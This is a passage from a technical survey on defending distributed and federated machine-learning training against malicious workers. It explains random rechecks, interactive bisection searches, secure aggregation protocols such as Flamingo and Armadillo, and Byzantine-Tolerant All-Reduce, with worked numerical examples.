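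Gupta and Vaidya suggest adjusting q during training. The server chooses the q that minimises

(1 − λ)(1 − E)² + λP²,  with λ = 1 − e^(−ℓ),

where E is the expected efficiency, P is the probability of a corrupted update and ℓ is the current average loss. A high loss makes λ large, which gives correctness priority over efficiency. For f = 2 and p = 0.5, the server checks about 85% of rounds when the loss is 2, but only 8% when it is 0.1. The rule requires a guess at p, which the attackers choose. It also checks least towards the end of training, when a corrupted update is hardest to repair.

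*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which covers verifying training on untrusted graphics processors, proposes concentrating checks on the rounds where an attack would be most valuable. The verifier checks round t with probability qₜ and hides these probabilities from the attacker. An attacker who lies in a fixed set of rounds escapes detection with a probability equal to the product of (1 − qₜ) over those rounds. Suppose the verifier can make 100 checks in 1,000 rounds. If it spreads them evenly, an attacker who lies in five of the last hundred rounds escapes with a probability of 59%. If it uses half its checks on those hundred rounds, the probability falls to 3%, but lies in the first 900 rounds become harder to catch. The paper's experiments used only even checking.

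The server can also make better use of its checks by more often testing outliers or workers with a poor record. Gupta and Vaidya further suggest combining the checks with a rule such as the trimmed mean, which limits the damage in unchecked rounds.

Despite their gaps, random checks can reach an accuracy that a rule like Krum cannot. Krum handles each round separately and ignores who sent which update. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that any method whose output stays the same when the participants' updates are shuffled within each round cannot reduce its error below a certain level, even if all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. Checks avoid this limit because the server keeps track of who sent false updates. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, study problems such as training two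 networks against each other. In their method, randomly chosen workers recompute gradients that others sent earlier. Their proof shows that training can then reach any desired accuracy without larger batches, provided everyone's data come from the same distribution. If the target accuracy is high enough, the theoretical convergence rate matches the rate without attackers.

*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Gupta and Vaidya's randomised scheme is especially effective when the faulty machines stay the same, since each one can be removed for good. If the attackers change, catching one gives little information about which machines will be faulty in the next round.

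### The envelope game

Gupta and Vaidya mention that the server could compute some gradients itself. Since the server trusts its own result, one such computation settles any dispute about that gradient. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) work out how few of these computations are needed to get an exact result in every round.

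They explain the problem with a game. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers, which they have sealed in separate envelopes. Dan wants to find the sum while opening as few envelopes as possible. He can also ask the three players questions, but two of them are liars, and he doesn't know which two.

Dan could begin by asking each player for all eight numbers, which takes 24 questions. Suppose they agree on everything except the first two.

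| Player | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 7 |
| Carol | 2 | 3 |

Any one of the three could be the honest player. A majority vote would favour Carol's numbers, but with two liars among three players, the majority can be wrong. If Dan opens the first envelope and finds a 2, he knows that Alice lied, but either Bob or Carol may still be honest, so he has to open the second envelope too. Two are always enough, because opening an envelope on which players disagree exposes at least one liar.

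Dan can ask fewer questions by searching for the disagreement instead of asking for every number. The first version of the work, *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023), gives an example with two players and the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Bob truthfully says that the sum is 10, and Alice says it is 2. Dan asks both for the sum of the first two numbers, and both say 3, so the last two must add up to 7 according to Bob and −1 according to Alice. He then asks for the third number, and both say 3, so the fourth must be 4 if Bob is honest and −4 if Alice is. Dan opens the fourth envelope, finds 4, and knows that Alice lied.

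Answering both follow-up questions truthfully didn't help Alice. Her total was wrong, so at least one of its two halves was also wrong, and each answer narrowed down where the error was.

With eight envelopes and three players, this takes at most 14 questions. Dan first asks each player for the total and the sum of the first four numbers, which takes six questions. He then picks two players whose totals differ and asks each two more questions to narrow the search to a single number. After opening that envelope, he may have to repeat the search with the remaining two players. This takes only four more questions because he already has their totals and half-sums.

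### From envelopes to gradients

In training, the numbers are the gradients of individual data points, the players are workers who all have the same data, and opening an envelope means the server computes a gradient. Each worker first sends the server the sum of its gradients, as in DRACO's repetition code. If the sums differ, the server runs the search.

The updates may have millions of parameters, but the server needs to follow only one on which the two workers disagree. At each step, one worker sends a single number and the other accepts or rejects it with one bit. With 10,000 data points, 14 halvings are enough to reach a single gradient.

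Hofmeister and colleagues calculate what their scheme requires with ten attackers and a model of a million 16-bit parameters. DRACO needs 21 workers to process the same data, while their scheme needs 11. This reduces communication from workers to the server by 48%, because ten fewer workers send a full update. By their formula, all the searches in a round add at most about 2,400 bits, compared with 16 million bits for a single update. The server computes at most ten gradients, and each worker computes 10,000.

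In the worst case, according to the formula, the searches can take up to 290 sequential exchanges of messages before the server can update the model. Such delays will be rare if the attackers are always the same machines, because the server can expel those it catches. To answer the questions, a worker must also store the gradients of individual data points or compute them again, and the comparison does not include this extra storage or computation.

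### Trading copies for server computations

So far, each group has had f+1 workers, which guarantees at least one honest worker. If the server instead gives the same data to f+u workers, at least u of them are honest and will report the same value. The server can therefore reject any value reported by fewer than u workers without computing anything itself.

Suppose a fourth player, Frank, joins the game, and both he and Carol are honest. Alice and Bob now have to tell the same lie, because Dan would dismiss a claim that only one player supports, but then a single envelope exposes both of them. In general, each gradient the server needs to compute exposes at least u liars, so it never needs to compute more than f/u, rounded down.

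A liar may agree with the honest workers' total and then give false answers during the search. Hofmeister and colleagues therefore have the server end each search by asking every worker on both sides whether they accept the final claim. The server accuses workers based on this answer rather than the side they started on.

A scheme that divides the workers into groups of f+u with the same data cannot guarantee fewer server computations. Hofmeister and colleagues prove this with an attack in which the liars form teams of u, and each team lies about a different gradient. For example, if f = 4 and u = 2, each group has six workers and the liars form teams of two.

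| Worker | First gradient | Second gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 6 |

The server computes the first gradient, gets 5, and exposes workers 1 and 2 as liars. There may be two more liars among the other four workers. If the second gradient is 6, the liars are workers 3 and 4, and if it is 8, they are workers 5 and 6. The server can't tell which pair is lying without computing that gradient too. Asking the workers more questions doesn't help, because the liars can answer as if their false values were true. With more teams, the same ambiguity remains until the server has computed every disputed gradient.

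The table shows the trade-off for f = 10.

| Copies of each gradient | Most gradients the server has to compute |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 |
| 14 or 15 | 2 |
| 16 to 20 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 |

Adding a twelfth copy halves the server's work. It takes at least 16 copies to reduce that work to one computation, and 21 to eliminate it. With 10,000 data points, ten computations are a small burden for the server, so there is little reason to make many extra copies to avoid them.

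Extra copies also help with slow workers. If v workers in a group fail to reply in time, and v is less than u, the server can still recover the exact sum, but it may have to compute up to f/(u−v) gradients, rounded down. With ten attackers, 12 copies and one slow worker, the server may have to compute up to ten gradients instead of five.

Communication also has a lower limit, because the server has to learn which of many possible sets of gradients is in dispute. For ten attackers, 11 copies and 10,000 data points, identifying the set takes at least 111 bits. The scheme uses 2,400 bits, about 22 times as many, and Hofmeister and colleagues leave open how much of this gap can be closed.

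### Workers with different sets of data

The search compares workers with identical data, which requires dividing the workers into groups. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) extends the search to any assignment that gives each data point to the same number of workers. Two workers may then have no data in common, so the server compares sets of workers, each large enough to determine the full sum.

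In Gupta and Vaidya's example with three workers, worker 3's update was too high by 4, so the sum computed from workers 2 and 3 was too low by 4 and the sum computed from workers 1 and 3 was too low by 2. An attacker in both pairs changes their results by different amounts, so the two pairs can't give the same false sum. In general, the server needs to compare f+1 such sets. Jain and colleagues prove that with fewer sets, the attackers could make them all give the same false sum.

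The server can then search by halves. It asks each worker for the part of its update that comes from the first two gradients. The honest answers are 11, −4 and −3. Suppose worker 3 answers honestly this time. The rest of each update must come from the third gradient. This remainder is 1 − (−4) = 5 for worker 2 and −9 − (−3) = −6 for worker 3. The server computes the third gradient itself and gets 5, which shows that worker 2's part is correct but worker 3's should have been −10. This one computation by the server replaces the three extra ones that Gupta and Vaidya's scheme required.

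This flexibility reduces the benefit of extra copies. With f+u copies, the scheme may need f+1−u server computations. For f = 10 and 12 copies (u = 2), it may need nine, compared with five when workers in a group have the same data. Whether a better scheme could close this gap is an open question.

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) considers tasks in which the server needs every individual result, not just the sum. It arranges the tasks in a circle, as in DRACO's cyclic code, so neighbouring workers share only some of their tasks. This gives attackers fewer opportunities to create disputes that the server must settle itself. With ten attackers, 11 copies of each task and as many tasks as workers, the server needs to do only six computations instead of ten. The advantage disappears once there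 are five times as many tasks as workers, which is usual when each data point is a separate task.

To save communication, Rajesh and colleagues have one worker per task send the full result, while the others send only one bit showing whether they agree with it. If the server finds that the chosen worker sent a false result, it requests the result from another worker.

### Searching a whole training run

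A server can also search over time for the first step at which two complete training runs diverged. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a client who hires several companies to train the same model, building on work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs. The client gets the correct model if at least one company is honest, so f+1 companies are enough when f of them are dishonest.

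Each company saves its model at intervals and sends a hash of each saved version, a short code that in practice changes if any parameter does. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first interval in which the two runs diverged. The companies repeat that part of the training, saving more often, until the divergence is narrowed to a single training step. The referee then compares the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and computes only the first one on which the companies disagree.

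With 20 saved versions at each stage, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so the client can act as referee. But if all the companies are dishonest, the referee will accept a false model. Cryptographic proofs make a second company unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation it verifies. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system for evaluating AI models that uses Verde.

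Like DRACO's majority votes, all these methods need honest machines to produce identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that ensures this by fixing the order of additions on different graphics processors. It increased training time for a billion-parameter language model by 67% on a processor with ample memory and by 374% on a smaller one. The library works only when each company trains on a single processor, which rules out the largest models for now.

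*TAO* (2025) allows small differences instead. It sets an error tolerance for each operation and searches for the operation whose results differ by more than rounding can explain. If the theoretical limit on rounding errors is too loose to decide, a committee votes based on the errors that honest machines typically make. This avoids the overhead of identical arithmetic, but recovery is only approximate, as with ByzShield's clusters of nearly equal replies.

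## Flamingo and Armadillo: stopping or finishing when individual updates are hidden

Krum and DRACO both need a server that reads every participant's update. In federated learning, this undermines the privacy that clients gain by keeping their data, because an update can leak information about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the first such protocol for federated learning in 2017. Plain averaging still works because it needs only the sum, but a defence that compares individual updates cannot run on the sum alone.

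### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 4 and 5. Each pair agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Numbers wrap around at 100, so 105 becomes 5 and −5 becomes 95. The first and second clients share the mask 20, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 11.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
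|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | +20 + 7 | 30 |
| Second | 4 | −20 + 11 | 95 |
| Third | 5 | −7 − 11 | 87 |

The numbers sent add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum. The server learns nothing about an update from its number alone, because the random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely, whatever the update.

Now suppose the third client is malicious and its update is 70. It sends the masked value 52, and the sum becomes 77. If the server knows that honest updates never exceed 10, it can detect a problem, because three honest updates can't add up to more than 30. But 52 looks no more suspicious than the other two masked values, 30 and 95. The distances that Krum would compute between these values depend almost entirely on the masks, and so does their median. The server also can't store the individual updates to investigate later, because it never receives them.

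Some defences still work when individual updates are hidden. Voting among groups of clients, as in FLCert, needs only the sum of each group's updates, although a small group's sum hides its members' updates poorly. Clients can also compute the distances between hidden updates through a joint cryptographic protocol. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, mention two systems that run rules like MultiKrum this way, but note that the comparisons these rules need are resource-intensive on protected data.

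### How Flamingo removes the masks

Phones often lose their connection. If the first client's message never arrives, the other two numbers add up to 82 instead of 9, because the masks 20 and 7 no longer cancel. The server then needs those two masks to correct the sum.

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) has a small group of randomly chosen clients, called decryptors, help the server remove the masks that hide individual updates. Each client generates its masks from short random seeds, encrypts the seeds, and sends them with its masked update. The decryptors hold shares of the decryption key, so the server can recover a seed only if more than a certain number of them cooperate. Only the first step of each sum involves all the clients. In a simulated network, training a model on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for an earlier protocol that needed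 every client in every step.

Each client also adds a second mask, which it shares with no other client. Without this mask, the server could read an update that arrived late, because it would already have recovered the masks that the client shared with others. For each client, the decryptors reveal only the shared masks if the update is missing, or only the second mask if it arrived. A server that obtained both could read the update, so the decryptors exchange signed lists of the clients that were online, and abort if too few of the lists are valid or too many clients are missing.

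This abort protects clients' privacy from a dishonest server but doesn't stop dishonest clients from poisoning the model. *Flamingo*'s formal security definition allows malicious clients to shift an honest server's result by any amount, so the basic protocol neither detects poisoning nor recovers from it.

### Abort, identifiable abort and guaranteed output

Cryptographers distinguish three guarantees for a joint computation that some participants may try to disrupt. Under detect and abort, the honest parties either get a correct result or learn that something is wrong and stop. Under identifiable abort, they may also have to stop, but if they do, they can identify at least one culprit. Under guaranteed output, they get a result whatever the malicious participants do.

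The ACORN-detect protocol (Bell et al., 2023) provides the first guarantee. It relies on commitments, which are codes that hide a number but prevent the client from changing it later. Each client commits to its update and its total mask, and proves that the number it sent is the sum of the two. The server can add up the commitments without opening them to check whether the clients' masks add up to the mask it removed.

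In the example above, the three clients' total masks are 27, −9 and −18, which add up to zero. Suppose the third client uses −28 instead of −18. The server now gets 2 instead of 12, and the committed masks add up to −10, so the server knows the sum is wrong. But the masks would also add up to −10 if the first client had added 10 instead of 20. The server knows only the total, so it can't tell which client cheated.

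Since the server can't tell whom to expel, one malicious hospital that takes part in every round can block training indefinitely. Choosing clients at random helps only if attackers are very rare. If 1% of phones are malicious and the server picks 1,000 for each round, only about one round in 23,000 will be free of attackers. Even if only 0.1% are malicious, about 63% of rounds will include at least one.

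The server could try to find the attacker by repeating the sum with fewer clients, but this could reveal individual updates. For example, if the sum is 12 with the third client and 7 without it, that client's update is 5. The attacker could also avoid detection by behaving honestly during the repeat.

With identifiable abort, the server can expel a culprit after every failed round, so f attackers can cause at most f failures, just as they could trigger at most f investigations under reactive redundancy. This limit holds only if expelled clients can't return under new accounts. Guaranteed output avoids these failures, but the server must be able to remove a cheater's contribution from a sum whose parts it cannot see.

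### How Armadillo completes the sum

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that finishes the sum despite malicious clients, a guarantee it calls disruption resistance. The server always receives the sum of the updates from honest clients that stay online, plus any contributions from malicious clients, each of which must lie within limits fixed in advance. A malicious client can therefore affect the result only by choosing a bad update within those limits.

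Armadillo doesn't use masks that cancel in pairs. Each client i picks a short secret key sᵢ and sends

yᵢ = A·sᵢ + eᵢ + Δ·xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the update, A is a public table of random numbers, eᵢ is a small random error and Δ is a large scaling factor. The numbers yᵢ add up to A times the sum of the keys, plus Δ times the sum of the updates, plus a small total error. Once the server knows the sum of the keys, it can subtract the first term and round away the error.

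For a simplified example, let A be 70 and Δ be 100.

| Client | Update | Key | Error | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 1 | 350 + 1 + 300 = 651 |
| Second | 4 | 12 | −2 | 840 − 2 + 400 = 1,238 |
| Third | 5 | 20 | 2 | 1,400 + 2 + 500 = 1,902 |

The numbers sent add up to 3,791 and the keys to 37. Subtracting 70 × 37 leaves 1,201, which rounds to 1,200, so the sum of the updates is 12. The errors are necessary because one key masks thousands of parameters. Without the errors, a server that could guess a few hundred of a client's parameters could solve for that client's key and read the rest.

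The clients also need to add up their keys without revealing them, which they do by secret sharing, again with the help of decryptors. Each client picks a random line whose height at zero is its key, and gives each decryptor the line's height at a different point. A decryptor can't learn anything about the key from one height, but two heights determine the line. In this example, the clients choose the lines 5 + 2x, 12 − x and 20 + 3x.

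| | Decryptor 1 | Decryptor 2 | Decryptor 3 | Decryptor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First client | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Second client | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Third client | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 41 | 45 | 49 | 53 |

Each decryptor sends only its total. The totals lie on the line 37 + 4x, so the keys add up to 37. If the third decryptor sends 60 instead of 49, the other three totals still lie on one line, and the server can correct the error. DRACO's cyclic code uses the same principle.

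If a malicious client gives some decryptors false shares, those decryptors may leave the client out while others include it. The decryptors' totals then cover different sets of clients and no longer lie on one line. Armadillo prevents this in three exchanges of messages.

1. Each client sends its masked update, commitments to the update, the key and every share, and encrypted shares for the decryptors. It also proves that it masked the update correctly, that the shares fit the key, and that the update is within the limits. The server removes any client whose proofs fail.
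2. Each decryptor compares its shares with the commitments. If one doesn't match, it sends the server a complaint, which includes the decrypted share and a proof that it decrypted the share correctly. The server checks each complaint and tells all decryptors which clients to leave out.
3. The decryptors add up the shares of the remaining clients. The server corrects any false totals and removes the masks.

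The proof attached to a complaint prevents a malicious decryptor from framing an honest client. Armadillo therefore identifies clients that break the protocol, with practically no false accusations, and still completes the sum.

A malicious client could exploit complaints by copying an honest client's encrypted share, submitting it as its own, and waiting for a decryptor to complain and reveal the contents. Armadillo prevents this by tying each encrypted share to the client that sent it, so a copy is invalid and the complaint reveals nothing.

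### Checking a number without seeing it

Suppose every parameter of an update must be a whole number from −B to B. A client can prove this for a hidden number x by finding three whole numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ such that

4x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² = 4B² + 1.

With B = 6, the right-hand side is 145. If x is 5, the first term is 100, and the remaining 45 equals 6² + 3² + 0². If x is 7, the first term is 196, which exceeds 145, and squares can't be negative, so no solution exists. A theorem by Legendre guarantees that three suitable numbers exist whenever x is within the limits. The client commits to all four numbers and proves, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equation. It also proves that they are too small for the equation to hold merely because the arithmetic wraps around.

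A similar equation limits the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Random weights combine the equations into one, which would almost certainly fail if any of them were false, so the client doesn't need a separate proof for each parameter.

### What a valid update can still do

"Valid" here means only that the update is small enough. A client that trains on mislabelled data or invents its update still passes if the update is within the limits. The server doesn't detect these attacks or identify the attackers.

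The limit does provide a form of approximate recovery. If no update can be longer than B and f of n clients are malicious, the average is at most 2fB/n away from the honest average. Unlike the guarantees for Krum, this one doesn't depend on how much the honest updates differ. But it can be too weak when the honest average is small. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clients are malicious, that B is 1.5 and that the honest average has a length of 0.05, because most of the honest updates cancel one another out. If all the attackers send updates of length 1.5 in the opposite direction, the overall average is

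0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 1.5 = −0.0275,

so the model moves the wrong way.

Tight limits on update size help against crude attacks. *Armadillo* cites a 2019 experiment by Sun and colleagues on backdoor attacks in which clients enlarge their updates to outweigh the others. Setting the limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost eliminated the attacks' effect, but it also requires one honest client in ten to shrink its update. More sophisticated attacks, including that of Fang and colleagues, can stay within such limits.

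The settings used to measure Armadillo's speed are much looser. Each parameter must be a whole number from −6 to 6, which ensures that the sum doesn't wrap around, and the length of an update must not exceed 512. The length limit has no effect for a model with about 1,000 parameters, because even an update of all sixes has a length of only about 190. Anyone using the protocol as a defence would have to choose limits to suit the model.

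### Who may be corrupt, and what Armadillo costs

The guarantees depend mainly on the decryptors. The tests used 512 of them and curves of degree 331 instead of straight lines, so that one curve could hide all 256 numbers in a key. The server needs 332 shares if all are correct, and two more for each false share. To keep the keys secret as well, Ma and colleagues require that at most 75 decryptors be malicious, in which case up to 30 others can drop out without the sum failing. If the server draws the decryptors at random from a population in which at most 5% are malicious and at most 5% drop out, the chance of exceeding these limits is below one in a quadrillion.

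Armadillo also assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A cheating server could send a decryptor an honest client's share with the wrong commitment, and the decryptor's complaint would then reveal the share. Flamingo protects privacy even if the server is malicious, but lets malicious clients spoil the sum. *Armadillo* explains that it is hard to protect both privacy and the sum in this way, because the usual method of proving privacy against a malicious server fails if clients must also prove that they computed their masks correctly. This doesn't rule out a protocol that protects both.

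If the server stores old messages, an attacker who later takes over enough decryptors can read past updates, unless the decryptors have replaced their keys and erased the old ones.

A client took about 1.1 seconds to prepare an update for a model with 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with 16,000, on a single core of a recent Apple laptop chip. For the larger model, the client spent about half of that time proving that the update was within the limits and most of the rest proving that the masking was correct. It sent 660 kilobytes, roughly ten times the size of the unprotected update at four bytes per parameter. The server took about 15 milliseconds to check each client's proofs. These models are tiny by current standards, and Ma and colleagues consider large language models out of scope.

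The main comparison is with ACORN-robust, which also completes the sum but finds cheaters through a series of disputes. With 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages, depending on the share of malicious clients, while Armadillo always needs three. Clients can drop out in each exchange. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3.3% of clients in each of three exchanges but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine the server has to wait longer for slow clients every time. In simulations, one sum took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. The ACORN-robust times are partly estimates because there was no implementation to measure.

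### Checking a dishonest server

These defences protect an honest server from its clients. A dishonest server could still collect good updates and then send the clients a false result. Clients can detect this without revealing their updates, provided that they are honest themselves.

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) uses random weights for this check. Suppose three clients have the two-parameter updates (3, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 2), which add up to (12, 3). After the server returns its result, the clients derive random weights from it, say 2 and 5. Each client multiplies its parameters by the weights and adds the products, which gives 11, 8 and 20. These add up to 39, which matches the correct result, since 2 × 12 + 5 × 3 = 39. With these weights, a false result of (14, 3) would give 43, so the clients would detect the tampering. The server can't tailor a false result to the weights, because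 any change to the result also changes the weights.

But if the third client is working with the server and reports 24 instead of 20, the reports add up to 43 and the false result passes the check. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that every client follows the protocol, and cite earlier work showing that verification is infeasible if clients help the server cheat. The check also covers only the addition, so it would confirm a sum that includes poisoned updates.

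### Proving that the server applied a robust rule

The scheme by Lesaignoux and colleagues, published in September 2026, addresses both malicious clients and a malicious server. The server receives every update in readable form, applies a filter, and publishes a proof that it applied the filter correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the updates.

The filter compares the directions of clients' updates. Each client scales its update to length 1 and commits to every parameter and to the original length. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction. It computes each update's cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It discards updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths. The timing tests used a threshold of 0.903, or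 an angle of about 25 degrees.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this filter because it takes relatively little computation to prove. The median requires sorting and Krum requires computing many distances, which would make the proofs much larger. A cosine still involves a division and square roots, so the server instead proves an equivalent inequality between squares. The server also commits to a hidden 1 for each accepted client and a hidden 0 for each rejected one. It proves that these numbers follow from the threshold and that the published average includes exactly the updates marked 1.

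The public proof doesn't reveal which clients the server rejected, or even how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how close to the threshold they can go, but it also keeps an honest client with unusual data from finding out that the server rejected it. The scheme proves that any rejection followed the rule, but not that the rejected client was malicious.

The server can't secretly leave out an update before filtering, because clients publish their signed commitments on a bulletin board that nobody can alter, and the verifier checks the proof against all commitments posted before the deadline. Clients therefore don't need to trust the server to compute the average correctly, though they must trust it with their updates. They also have to trust the bulletin board and a registration system that stops anyone from submitting twice. Unless each client proves that it scaled its update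 correctly, clients must assume that the server isn't helping a malicious client submit a badly scaled one.

In tests with three datasets, six attacks and 10% to 40% malicious clients, accuracy with the filter was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum 4.1. The filter's lead over the median is too small to justify choosing it for robustness, but it suggests that a rule that is easy to prove need not be much weaker. FLAegis, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers that is impractical to prove, lost 1.8 points. The filter did worst under an attack adapted from Fang and colleagues. With 40% malicious clients, that attack reduced the filter's accuracy on tweets to about 75%, while the median and Krum stayed near 79%.

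This filter tests an update's direction but sets no limit on its length beyond what the arithmetic requires, so an attacker whose update points roughly the right way can gain influence by making it longer. Armadillo limits an update's length but not its direction.

The table gives estimated times in seconds for one training round. The last column applies if clients also prove that they scaled their updates correctly.

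| Parameters | Clients | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Checking the clients' proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 | 86 | 168 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 | 84 | 168 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 | 842 | 1,682 |

With a million parameters and 1,000 clients, producing the proofs for 500 rounds would take more than ten days. Lesaignoux and colleagues have smaller groups of institutions in mind, such as hospitals training on medical scans, where collecting the data can take much longer than the cryptography.

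## Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce: accusing and banning without a trusted server

All the defences so far involve a server, though some do not require fully trusting it. Volunteers who pool their computers to train a model may have nobody to run a server, and exchanging full updates with hundreds of machines would overload most servers. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this situation with Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, in which workers average their gradients among themselves, recheck one another's work at random and ban any worker they catch sending false results.

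The protocol identifies attackers and limits the damage they do before it bans them. It requires that every worker can read the data, that honest machines produce identical results, and that attackers are a minority.

### One round of the protocol

Machines in a datacentre often average their gradients without a server, using a family of methods called All-Reduce. In the version that the protocol builds on, each of the n workers splits its gradient into n parts and sends one part to each worker. The third worker, for example, receives everyone's third part, averages them and sends the result to the others. Each worker sends about twice as much data per round as its gradient contains, however many workers there are.

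A malicious worker can therefore lie about its own gradient or about the average of the part it is in charge of. The protocol uses six steps to guard against both lies.

1. Each worker computes the gradient for a batch that a public random seed assigns to it.
2. It splits the gradient into n parts and broadcasts a signed hash of each.
3. It sends each part to the worker in charge of it, who compares the part with its hash.
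4. The worker in charge combines the parts by centred clipping, which limits the pull of outliers. It broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
5. The workers jointly draw a random number. It determines a test of the results and selects m validators, each with one worker to check.
6. In the next round, each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one.

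The hashes must come before the draw for the same reason that Gupta and Vaidya's server waits for the updates before deciding whether to check them. Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, however, has no server to make that decision in secret.

The workers draw the number using a method based on Blum's 1983 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone. Each worker picks a random string of bits and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes have arrived, the workers reveal their strings and combine them, setting each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that position. The result is unpredictable as long as one worker is honest. An attacker who waits to reveal its string last could work out the result early and refuse to continue, so the others ban any worker that refuses and draw again.

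### Testing an average without seeing its parts

Only the worker in charge of a part sees what everyone sent for it. The others can still test its result, because when the worker repeats centred clipping until the result stops changing, the clipped differences between the values and the result add up to zero. Suppose the five values for one parameter are 3, 4, 4, 5 and −66, and the clipping radius is 1, so each difference is clipped to at most 1 in size. The correct result is 3.67, which gives clipped differences of −0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and −1. If the worker announces 3 instead, the clipped differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 2.

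Each worker knows its own value and the announced result, so it can report its clipped difference. But with millions of parameters, these reports would be as large as the gradients. The workers therefore use the random number from step 5 to generate a random direction, and each reports a single number for how far its difference extends in that direction. These numbers must also add up to zero. The worker in charge committed to its result before the direction was generated, so it can't choose an error that the direction will miss.

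If the worker who sent −66 is an accomplice, it can bring the total back to zero by reporting −3 instead of −1. But a validator who recomputes the accomplice's gradient will find that the report was false. The workers then ban both the accomplice and the worker in charge, who had all the parts and should have objected.

Workers also check how far each result is from their own gradients. If more than half report a distance above a set limit, everyone repeats that part of the averaging.

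### Settling an accusation

A validator that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation. Every worker then recomputes the accused worker's gradient from the public seed and compares its hash with the one broadcast in step 2. The workers ban the accused if the hashes differ and the accuser if they match. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi for this rule, because its first law punishes an accuser who cannot prove a charge of murder.

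Every accusation therefore removes an attacker, whether the accuser or the accused was lying. As under reactive redundancy, at most f accusations can occur, and each requires every worker to compute one extra gradient.

Each honest worker judges accusations independently, by running the same calculation on the same signed messages. Because there is no vote, attackers can't frame an honest worker by outvoting the others, as colluders can in DRACO when they form a majority in a group. Workers also collect all the accusations made during a round and process them in a fixed order, so the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

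A malicious validator can approve an accomplice's false gradient without risk to itself, so only checks by honest validators count. With 16 workers, seven of them malicious, and one validator per round, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker in a given round is 1/16 × 9/15, or about 1 in 27. An attacker who sends a false gradient in every round will last about 27 rounds on average, and fewer once other attackers have been banned.

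### Disputes that nobody can prove

If one worker reports that another never sent its part of the gradient, and the other says it did, recomputing the gradient cannot settle the dispute because no third worker saw the exchange. The protocol therefore lets any worker remove any other, but the worker that does so is also removed.

An honest worker will use this power only against an attacker. An attacker may use it against an honest worker, but it then goes too. Each use therefore removes at least one attacker and at most one honest worker. If attackers are in the minority, their share can only shrink, because

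(f − 1)/(n − 2) < f/n whenever f < n/2.

If seven of 16 workers are attackers (43.8%), removing two workers, at least one of them an attacker, leaves at most six attackers among 14 (42.9%). If nine of the 16 were attackers, removing one attacker and one honest worker would raise the attackers' share from 56.3% to 57.1%.

The rule protects the model better than it protects the project, because attackers can use it to remove honest workers. In a group of 16, seven attackers could each get themselves and an honest worker removed, leaving only two workers. Mutual removal also doesn't establish which worker in a pair is guilty. In the arithmetic, anyone who misses a deadline counts as malicious, so if an honest volunteer's internet connection fails at the wrong moment, the rule can remove two honest workers and no attackers.

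Tupitsa and colleagues apply mutual removal to every mismatch. A server draws the checkers, and whenever a checker's result differs from that of the worker it checked, the server removes both. The rest of the group never has to recompute anything, but an honest checker that catches an attacker is removed along with it.

### How bans improve convergence

Clipping limits the harm attackers can do in one round, and bans limit the number of rounds in which they can do it. If the clipping radius is τ, f attackers who send false gradients can shift a result by at most τf/n. Gupta and Vaidya's random checks, combined with plain averaging, limit only the number of rounds.

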